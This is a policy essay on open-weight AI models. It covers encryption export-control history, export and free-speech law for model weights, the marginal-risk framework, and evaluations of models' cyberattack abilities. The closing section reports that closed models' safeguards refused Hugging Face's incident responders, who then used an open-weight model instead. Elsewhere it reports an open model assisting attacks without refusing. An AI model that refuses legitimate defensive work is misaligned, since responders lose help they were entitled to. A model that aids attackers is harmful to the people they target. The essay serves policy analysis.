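The controls also lasted longer than the usual story suggests. For two decades after the January 2000 rules relaxed them, people who published encryption source code online still had to email the US government a copy or the web address. The Commerce Department dropped that requirement for standard forms of encryption only in 2021 and kept it for unusual ones. Encryption products are still on its control list. Programmers could live with these requirements because they didn't have to wait for permission to publish. The government abandoned its strict policy but kept a moderate one, so someone who wanted developers to notify the government before publishing very capable weights could also cite this history.

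### Weak keys that outlived the rules

People who favour restrictions on weights have generally said little about the damage encryption controls did after they ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s companies built web servers that also accepted weak "export-grade" methods so that foreign customers with export browsers could connect. Those customers no longer needed the weak methods after 2000, but many servers still accepted them because nobody had removed the code.

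In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, could change a modern browser's request into one for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a weak 512-bit key. (This type of key has to be much longer than the ones Netscape used for messages, because attackers can find it by factoring a large number instead of guessing.) A bug in several major browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept the weak key even though they had not requested one. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing power and read passwords or change the page.

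Two months later, another group of researchers announced Logjam, which used the same trick against a different method of agreeing on a key. This time the main fault was in the protocol's design, so even a browser without the FREAK bug could be vulnerable. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were open to the attack. Many of them used the same large prime number in their calculations, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then break individual connections in about a minute.

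The victims in 2015 included Americans, whom the export controls were supposed to protect, and they were using browsers written long after the controls had ended. FREAK and Logjam are therefore good evidence that a government can't always confine a deliberate weakness to foreigners or remove it later by changing the law.

It's less clear what the crypto wars imply for model weights. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't create weakened software that could stay in use after people forgot about it. The closest equivalent to the export rules on encryption would be a rule that let developers publish only models with certain abilities removed, which other companies might then build into security products. A model that has never learned how attacks work may be worse at recognising them, and it could remain in those products for years. CISA's suggestion that developers filter training data carries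 some of this risk, though developers can filter out knowledge of biological weapons without making a model worse at protecting computers.

Numerical limits can also affect what companies build. Netscape made a 40-bit browser because the government would approve 40 bits. ChinaTalk noted that Chinese developers could avoid one of the proposed thresholds by releasing models with slightly fewer than two trillion weights. The rule would then control a model's size rather than what it could do, although the smaller model would not be defective in the way that a 40-bit key was.

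### Export law for model weights

The United States issued its first export controls on AI model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The regulation, known as the AI diffusion rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the Commerce Department would normally refuse licences except for a short list of countries, and it believed that no existing model met the criteria.

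The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, and any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. Suppose a company released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Another company could then export, without a licence, the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, even though that was above the original threshold. Each time somebody published a larger model, the rule would have covered a narrower range of closed ones.

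In this respect the government treated weights more leniently than it had treated encryption. US export rules generally don't cover published information, but in the 1990s the government made an exception for encryption software, so posting a program online could count as exporting it. The 2025 rule made no such exception for weights. Officials had apparently accepted that it was pointless to control something anyone could already download, but not that all controls on weights were pointless, since they still wanted to keep the most advanced closed models from leaving the country.

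On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the rule's main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The first objection is close to what the Center for Data Innovation had said about encryption.

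The rule's text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026, GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect, even though Commerce was acting as if it were not (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). A new regulation removed the category for model weights on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also removed a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

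The November regulation concentrates on chips. Among other things, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This makes it harder for those companies to train models but does not affect weights they have already published. The regulation also relies on controlling scarce equipment, and the encryption rules of the 1990s offer little precedent for that.

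Commerce can still act against a particular company, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mondaq's account of the order says the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department also treated giving someone access to a model as an export for the first time. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so Americans lost access too. It is unsettled whether Commerce could use such an order to stop an American developer from publishing weights.

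## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

An American developer ordered not to publish model weights could challenge the order under the First Amendment, which protects speech from restriction by federal and state governments. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought a similar challenge in the 1990s, when the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. Supporters of open weights cite his case and two later ones to argue that source code is a form of expression, and they argue that model weights are like source code. If they are right, a ban on publishing weights would restrict speech, and the government would have to justify it in court.

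A 2024 comment to NTIA led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might find that "export controls on the publication of model weights implicate the First Amendment", according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) was less tentative and told NTIA that the amendment "constrains the ability of government to limit the publication and use of open models".

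### Bernstein's case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in two programs, and the State Department said he needed a licence to publish any of them. A district judge ruled for him and even suggested that object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs, was a protected language. The government appealed.

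In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations. A cryptographer can state a method exactly in source code, and colleagues can then compile and test it. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did when somebody ran it. The majority answered that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a function.

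Much of the ruling was about the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline if they referred the application to the president, and applicants couldn't ask a court to review the final decision. The judges called this an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. They also stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive ("Much of it surely is not"), and their holding did not cover object code.

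That September the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The larger group never ruled, because the government let Bernstein publish Snuffle first. The opinion therefore binds no court, including those in California, where OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters. Judges elsewhere have still cited its reasoning, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, calls the case a landmark that established code as speech.

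### Junger and Corley

Rulings from two other appeals courts still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It did not decide whether the export controls were constitutional.

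*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied to the program's source code, but it upheld an order against publishing it. In the court's view, the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

The outcome of such cases often depends on how closely a court examines the law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, and the government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that don't depend on content. The government then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden speech much more than necessary.

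After *Corley*, a developer could persuade a court that weights are speech and still lose the case. Supporters of publication have also had trouble applying the encryption cases to other kinds of files. In a dispute over designs for 3D-printed guns, a Fifth Circuit judge cited *Corley* in favour of publication, but only in a dissent.

### Who reads weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are too unlike source code for these cases to help. He thinks *Bernstein* showed only that code can be speech. In his view, whether a particular piece of code is speech depends on whether people use it mainly to communicate or to make a machine do something.

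A programmer can read the login program's source code and find the mistake that makes it accept a blank password. A compiler translates that code into object code, which the computer runs. Programmers rarely read object code, and Rozenshtein notes that courts have avoided repeating the district judge's claim that it is protected speech. But object code is at least a translation of something a person wrote.

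No one writes a model's weights, and even an expert can't tell what they do by reading them. Rozenshtein prints a toy model's source code alongside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but the weights are just a block of numbers. He concludes that weights are instructions for a machine and that publishing them is not generally protected speech, although publishing the papers and source code behind a model may be.

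He allows for exceptions. If somebody published weights as a protest against AI regulation, for example, the First Amendment would apply. The government could still win if its reasons were important and unrelated to the protest.

### Weights as research material

Researchers learn from weights, as the experiments on hidden objectives showed. They can also publish a modified model so that others can check their findings. The judges in *Bernstein* valued source code partly because cryptographers could use it to test one another's work, and weights are useful to AI researchers in a similar way.

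Rozenshtein borrows his answer from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* with the example of a new kind of padlock. The best way to explain how the padlock works may be to hand it to someone and let them take it apart. But if that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech, since people can learn about any object by examining it.

This answer is convincing for a commercial model that people download mainly to get work done, but less so for a small model that a researcher publishes as evidence for a paper's claims. A court could treat that release as part of a scientific argument, much as the panel treated Snuffle, without protecting every release of Llama.

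### Weights as edited speech

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) defends a much broader right. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, considers a language model's weights to be data representing a huge collection of human writing. Developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis would treat the curation of a language model the same way. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the developer's choices give the model a point of view.

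He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD or the raw numbers in a digital photograph either, but the First Amendment still protects music and pictures.

But a CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, whereas a language model writes new text, some of which its developer would reject. Paradis accepts that models transform their sources far more than a CD does, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this decisive. Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, disagree in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that the Supreme Court protects conduct as communication when somebody intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, and that raw weights meet neither condition.

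Another weakness in the comparison with editing is that people who download gpt-oss can't see which documents OpenAI chose for training, while newspaper readers can see which articles the editor chose. A court might not require the selection to be visible, but its absence from view makes the weights a strange way to express an editorial judgment.

Some restrictions would target ideas, whether or not weights in general count as protected speech. Paradis describes how Chinese officials review a model's training data and its answers to check that it expresses approved views. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that American courts would rightly strike down a law against AI systems that criticise the government. A licensing agency could cause a similar problem less openly. It could say it was regulating a danger if it refused to let a developer publish weights because the model could help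 someone make a biological weapon, but it would be judging ideas if it refused because the model's political answers were biased.

### The people who use the model

A developer could also appeal to the rights of users. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. A ban on weights might similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He thinks this argument would seldom help open-weight models, since most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights. His reasoning is weaker for a hospital that needs to keep patients' records on its own computers. It also depends on closed models remaining available, and in June 2026 a government letter led Anthropic to take two of them offline.

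Lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers are speech. The Lawfare article concludes that they are generally not human expression, and that models should receive the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for expression. It gives the example of ChatGPT declaring that Paul is the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI think otherwise. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce. They add that it protects listeners as well as speakers, and that the Supreme Court has applied it even to foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it.

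Supporters revived the argument based on use after the government restricted Anthropic's models. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a mid-2026 post by thezvi, quoted Preston Byrne's claim that someone who uses a language model is both speaker and listener, so rules about its use regulate expressive conduct. It also quoted Dean Ball, who wanted people to bring First Amendment cases but thought they needed better arguments than "code is speech". thezvi doubted that courts would accept Byrne's view. If they did, he expected the government to stop companies from training powerful models, which would leave no such models to publish.

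### A licence to publish

Mark and Scher examined how courts might treat a law requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. They favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but they do not expect courts to protect weights, which they compare to object code.

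Paradis expects almost the reverse. He thinks algorithms are mostly instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely, and that a language model's weights deserve the strongest protection. Lawyers can reach different conclusions because the encryption cases were about text that people wrote and read, and people don't write or read weights.

Even if courts did protect weights, Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive. The law would have to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let applicants go to court, and make the government justify each refusal. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules largely because they lacked such safeguards. An agency that tried to stop publication with an unpublished letter, like the one Commerce sent Anthropic, would probably have more trouble defending its action.

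Mark and Scher admit that a court might apply strict scrutiny, because regulators would judge models partly by the text they produced. They think the government could meet that standard for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid an organisation to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less confident that the government could meet the standard for the danger that people will lose control of an AI system, which some judges may find too speculative.

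The government would find it harder to ban publication outright. To stop a newspaper from publishing secrets, it has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It persuaded a judge of this in 1979, and he blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

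### No ruling on weights

As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether publishing model weights is protected speech, and no pending lawsuit appears to raise the question directly. One likely reason is that developers have had few restrictions to challenge. The January 2025 export rule exempted published weights, and California's SB 1047, which Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein had expected to survive intermediate scrutiny, was vetoed and never reached a court.

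Anthropic won a First Amendment case in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for disagreeing with it over military uses of the Claude model. The ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and did not depend on whether Claude's weights are speech. The government could still appeal, and Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* warned that another court with a related case pending might reach the opposite conclusion.

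In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

The slogan "code is speech" makes the law sound more settled than it is. Even *The Open Weight Paradox*, which treats the export exemption for published weights as a problem, describes "longstanding First Amendment protections for code as speech" as a genuine barrier to restrictions. But supporters of open weights who rely on the slogan leave out that the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, and that the court in *Corley* recognised code as speech and still upheld the order against publishing it.

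Even if the critics are right about the First Amendment, restrictions could still be bad policy. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say they disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, and Rozenshtein generally supports open-source models. Mark and Scher call licensing a sound policy, but their legal analysis can't show that an American licence would keep dangerous models from people who can download Chinese ones. Foreign models could also matter in court, because under either form of scrutiny judges ask whether a law serves the government's purpose. A developer could cite equally capable foreign weights as evidence that banning its own would achieve little.

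## Marginal risk and the comparison with existing hacking tools

The effect of a ban on publishing model weights depends on what people could do without those weights. A fraudster gains little from a new open-weight model if he can already get the same help from a closed model, a search engine or an older open-weight model, but he may gain a lot if he can't.

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues published a method for judging releases by their marginal risk. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but several worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI. Basdevant and colleagues set out the method's steps in their paper on openness that May, and NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk in its July report.

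### Six steps from threat modelling

The method comes from threat modelling, a routine exercise in computer security. Before engineers decide how to protect a hospital's patient records, they write down who might want the records, how those people could get in, and which defences already exist. Without this step, they may buy expensive protection against foreign spies and overlook a former employee whose password still works.

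Kapoor and colleagues divided the same exercise into six steps for open-weight models. Someone studying spear phishing, which means sending scam emails tailored to their recipients, would:

1. Say who would send the emails, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much harm such emails do already, without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and the warnings that operating systems display.
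4. Look for evidence that scammers with an open-weight model do more harm than they would by writing the emails themselves or using a closed model.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond, for example with better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

The comparison in the fourth step can completely change the conclusion. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues warned that open language models could give people accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Other researchers pointed out that this information was already on the internet. Both claims were correct, and someone who heard only one would misjudge the danger.

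The comparison can also count against closed models. Users bypass the safeguards on closed models too, through prompting, so an analyst has to check how well those safeguards work before treating a closed release as the safe alternative.

### What the earlier studies lacked

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. The studies dealt with phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images of real people, and images of child sexual abuse. Only the study on images of child sexual abuse covered every step.

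The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write. But propagandists also have to run fake accounts and hide them from social media companies. That probably costs more than the writing, and the study didn't estimate it. The cyberattack study was the paper by Seger and colleagues that argued against treating a model like software its developer can patch. It discussed malware in general terms, without saying who would make it or whether they could get similar help from a closed model or the internet.

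The reviewers stressed that a study could be incomplete without being flawed. An incomplete study just didn't show, on its own, that open-weight models increased the risk. The reviewers had chosen studies that discussed openness, whether or not they were meant to compare open models with anything else. Their table therefore shows where evidence was missing in early 2024, not that the dangers were small.

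Some critics took "marginal" risk to mean low risk. In the comments on AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the paper's authors, one reader cited a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its chief financial officer. The authors replied that a marginal risk can be very large, and that they had proposed the method to find out whether it is.

Another reader asked why the phishing study didn't count as evidence, since it had shown that language models could help scammers write many more emails. The reply was that the study hadn't shown that the emails would get past existing defences, and that a closed model probably wouldn't stop the scammers anyway, because a phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to, and a model that refused to write persuasive, personal emails would be useless to marketers.

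The reader pointed out that a company running a closed model knows which account is requesting an email and what else that account has asked for, and can compare the account with others. This is a good answer, because an account that writes 5,000 slightly different messages from a bank's "fraud department" looks suspicious, even though nobody can recognise a phishing email from its text alone. A company could measure how many scammers it would catch this way, but neither side had figures.

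### Automated searches for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples, one of which was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security flaws. They treated writing malware as a separate threat and complained that researchers who discuss the "cybersecurity risk" of open models often lump such threats together.

Hackers, criminal groups and governments could all misuse automated searches for software flaws without open-weight models. Fuzzers send programs huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and record which inputs make them fail. Codenomicon was improving a tool much like this when it found Heartbleed. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a system's security by trying to break into it, is free for anyone to download. Attackers also had the advantage Anderson described, since they need only one flaw while defenders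 have to worry about all of them.

Defenders also have protections. A software company can run a fuzzer on its own code before attackers do. It can offer a bug bounty, which gives hackers a reason to report flaws instead of using them. Companies also protect important systems in layers, so that someone who gets in through a flaw in the website still can't reach the customer database.

The paper then examined what open-weight models added. It reported no known evidence that criminals had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws. Sellers on criminal marketplaces advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. In the paper's test, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the mistake in code taken from a recently published flaw, so a hacker could get this kind of help from a closed model too. The closed model's developer could watch for misuse,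 but a programmer checking her own code might send the same request as a hacker checking someone else's.

Models could also help defenders. Researchers have used them to expand the code covered by OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google has used them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders can also give a model records from their own systems that outsiders normally can't see.

The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Its stated assumptions were that defenders would "continue to have better access to state-of-the-art vulnerability detection tools", that they would pay for and use those tools, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

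These are large assumptions, and the evidence for them was limited. Criminals seldom publish their methods, so the lack of known cases was only weak evidence that none existed. One short piece of code also can't show that two models are equally useful to a hacker.

The other example, fake sexual images of real people, led to a very different conclusion. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models could be fine-tuned on photographs of a particular woman and then used by people with no skill. Some of the models ran on a phone. The paper found a considerable marginal risk, but argued that restricting the general models could not prevent it because they were already widely available. It recommended acting against the specially tuned versions and the sites that spread the images. The method therefore doesn't always favor openness, although in this case it still led to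 remedies other than withholding weights.

### The record of published hacking tools

Fuzzers and Metasploit are dual-use tools that help people both to protect systems and to break into them. Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish such tools. In 2024 CISA wrote that the "general consensus among the security community" was that publication helped defenders more than it harmed them. It added that attackers would often get the tools anyway, which is a claim about marginal risk. CISA cited no study for either claim.

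Fuzzers are the best evidence for the agency's view. *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares authors with the 2024 framework, says that fuzzers mainly strengthened defence because defenders could use them too. Anthropic made the same argument in April 2026 when it described Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at finding flaws. It wrote that people had also worried about fuzzers at first, and that most security tools had historically helped defenders more than attackers. Although Anthropic had no reason to promote open weights, it had a reason to reassure people about its own model.

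Governments have also published such tools on purpose. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It then released those systems as open source, according to Stout (2026) in *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

Attackers have done serious damage with published tools. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy showed with his free program Mimikatz that an intruder could read users' passwords from a Windows computer's memory. Security testers still use it. The people behind NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and paralysed companies around the world, built a modified version of Mimikatz into it.

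Neither case shows whether publication does more good than harm. That would require estimating how many attacks the tools prevented and how many would have happened without them. The consensus CISA described was also among security professionals, who use these tools at work. A small clinic with no security staff bears some of the risk but benefits only if its software suppliers use the tools on its behalf.

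The comparison between fuzzers and models has limits too. A fuzzer reports that a program crashed, and a person usually has to work out why and whether an attacker could exploit it. A capable model can do some of that work itself. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI can also find many kinds of flaws that fuzzers miss and is easier to apply to new programs. The post presents this as grounds for hope, because defenders who found every flaw first would leave attackers with nothing new to exploit. But for the same reasons, an attacker who had the model first would gain more from it than from a fuzzer.

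The record of security tools also provides little evidence about misuse outside computing. Published hacking tools help defenders because a company can use them to attack its own systems, see what breaks and repair it. A retired teacher can't use a phishing model to correct her tendency to trust emails that appear to come from her bank, and a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image can't protect herself with the program that made it.

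### When small increases add up

Marginal risk has another weakness that appears only when there are many releases. Suppose a government permits any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk left by the one before. If the risk starts at 100, it is 110 after the first release and 121 after the second, because the second release adds 10 percent of 110. After the fifth it is

100 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 161

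The risk has grown by 61 percent, though no single release raised it by more than 10 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by experts from many countries, called this a "boiling frog" scenario.

A new model's marginal risk depends on the baseline the analyst compares it with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the paper's example, the world after the fifth release is 10 percent worse than it was just before that release and 61 percent worse than it was originally. The paper found that AI companies did not consistently say which kind of baseline they used.

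*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes company safety policies that let a developer weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible idea in general but distrusts this use of it. A company can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and one careless release could lead several other companies to lower their standards at the same time. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless model adds to the damage even if the first is just as bad.

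OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss and concluded that the models were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The article calls this comparison a moving target and says that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI may well have been right about gpt-oss, but the next developer could include gpt-oss in its baseline, and the one after that could include both releases.

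*Marginal risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, objects more bluntly that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering people's lives. It argues that companies should agree not to build dangerous systems instead of pointing to one another.

A developer could reply that it controls only its own model. If a fraudster can choose from ten similar models, withholding an eleventh will hardly hinder him, but a hospital that wanted to use it still loses something. This defence is reasonable for a single developer but much weaker for a government, which can make rules for many developers at once and so has to consider the combined effect of their models.

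The total risk doesn't have to rise. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If defenders in the example cut the total risk by 10 percent after each release, each round would multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, leaving it about 5 percent lower after five rounds. Assessing each release separately would not reveal this decline.

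Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and told analysts to consider how defences would change. An analyst could therefore use their six steps with a fixed baseline and avoid most of the problem. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use many different baselines in practice, and warns that risk could rise across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

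### What the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues said that their method isn't enough on its own to determine whether to release a model. It has no step for weighing the benefits of a release against the added risk, or for counting what people lose if the developer keeps the weights private. A developer could be right to publish a model with a large marginal risk if it saved many lives, and wrong to publish a useless model with even a small one.

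*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open-weight models of a certain ability let researchers outside AI companies work on safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Its author thinks this could reduce the danger of people losing control of AI, but says the calculation depends on difficult estimates. There is also no common unit for comparing such a benefit with a rise in computer crime.

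The method also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, because an analyst can't name the attacker or describe the existing defences for misuse that nobody has imagined. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged this and deliberately excluded AI takeover scenarios. This gap matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody can withdraw published weights.

More than two years later, the evidence the authors asked for was still scarce. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models with closed models and existing tools, but says that most evaluations don't do so systematically. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release can go out of date, since people may later fine-tune the model to be more dangerous. It would require the most testing for any open-weight model more capable than the best closed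 ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

The finding of low marginal risk in 2024 depended on defenders having better tools, and by 2026 researchers could check part of that assumption. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

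AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on a long attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the long attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model of about that age that wasn't among the best even when it was released. Nobody was trying to stop the attacker in these simulations, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

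Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, and AISI asked again. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies may care more about the price difference than about a few months of progress, so comparing ability alone could understate the risk a release adds.

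AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but it isn't much time. Even if a software company used a new closed model to find a flaw on the day the model came out, Project Zero's schedule of 90 days for a fix and 30 more for customers to install it would take about four months, the short end of AISI's estimate. Most flaws would take longer than a day to find, and some customers would be as slow to install the fix as those still running the faulty Log4j.

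The gap between open-weight and closed models may change. AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would match the unusually large improvements in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

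Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a gap of about six months between closed and open models is somewhat reassuring, because the closed models could warn people of dangers and help them prepare. It describes criminals as a greater concern, but predicts that governments would ban open weights after the first serious attack, before the damage became catastrophic. However, a ban at that point would leave the attackers with the copies they already had.

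### Which defenders get the best tools

Defenders benefit from the gap only if they can use the closed models. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had assumed, since it gave some defenders a better tool before attackers could get one.

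Those defenders found Mythos Preview useful. Cloudflare, which protects a large number of websites, reported that the model could combine several small flaws into a working demonstration of an attack, so its engineers spent much less time deciding whether a report was real. The maintainers of curl had no such help when the same work overwhelmed them and they stopped paying for reports.

Older protections also held up. Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos is here* reports that Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel but couldn't exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. Years of work on extra layers of protection had made the flaws much harder to exploit. This supports the 2024 analysis's emphasis on layered defence, though the evidence covers only one model and one well-maintained program.

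Most defenders were not in the programme. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies while doing little about the weaknesses that make attacks possible. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and he thinks cheap open models running on the devices themselves may be the only affordable way to do it.

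Restricting access also helps only for a limited time. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful offensive tools away from malicious people. Interconnects, an advocate of open weights, argues against the alarm in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* but admits that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos is a harder case than earlier ones, because the danger to computer systems is no longer hypothetical.

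### The Hugging Face investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to use closed models, which refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this was because the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the switch attracted even more attention than the attack.

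Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a closed model's developer might fail to stop a criminal because legitimate and malicious searches for flaws can look the same. At Hugging Face, the same problem led safeguards to block the defenders. Better closed models existed, but the staff couldn't use the ones they tried when they needed them.

The incident gave advocates of open weights such as Coin Center a good example, but Hugging Face was more cautious. While it advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaint on to the developers.

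The attack came from an evaluation of OpenAI's own models, according to OpenAI (2026), but a criminal could have used GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did. The case therefore doesn't show that open weights favour defenders in general.

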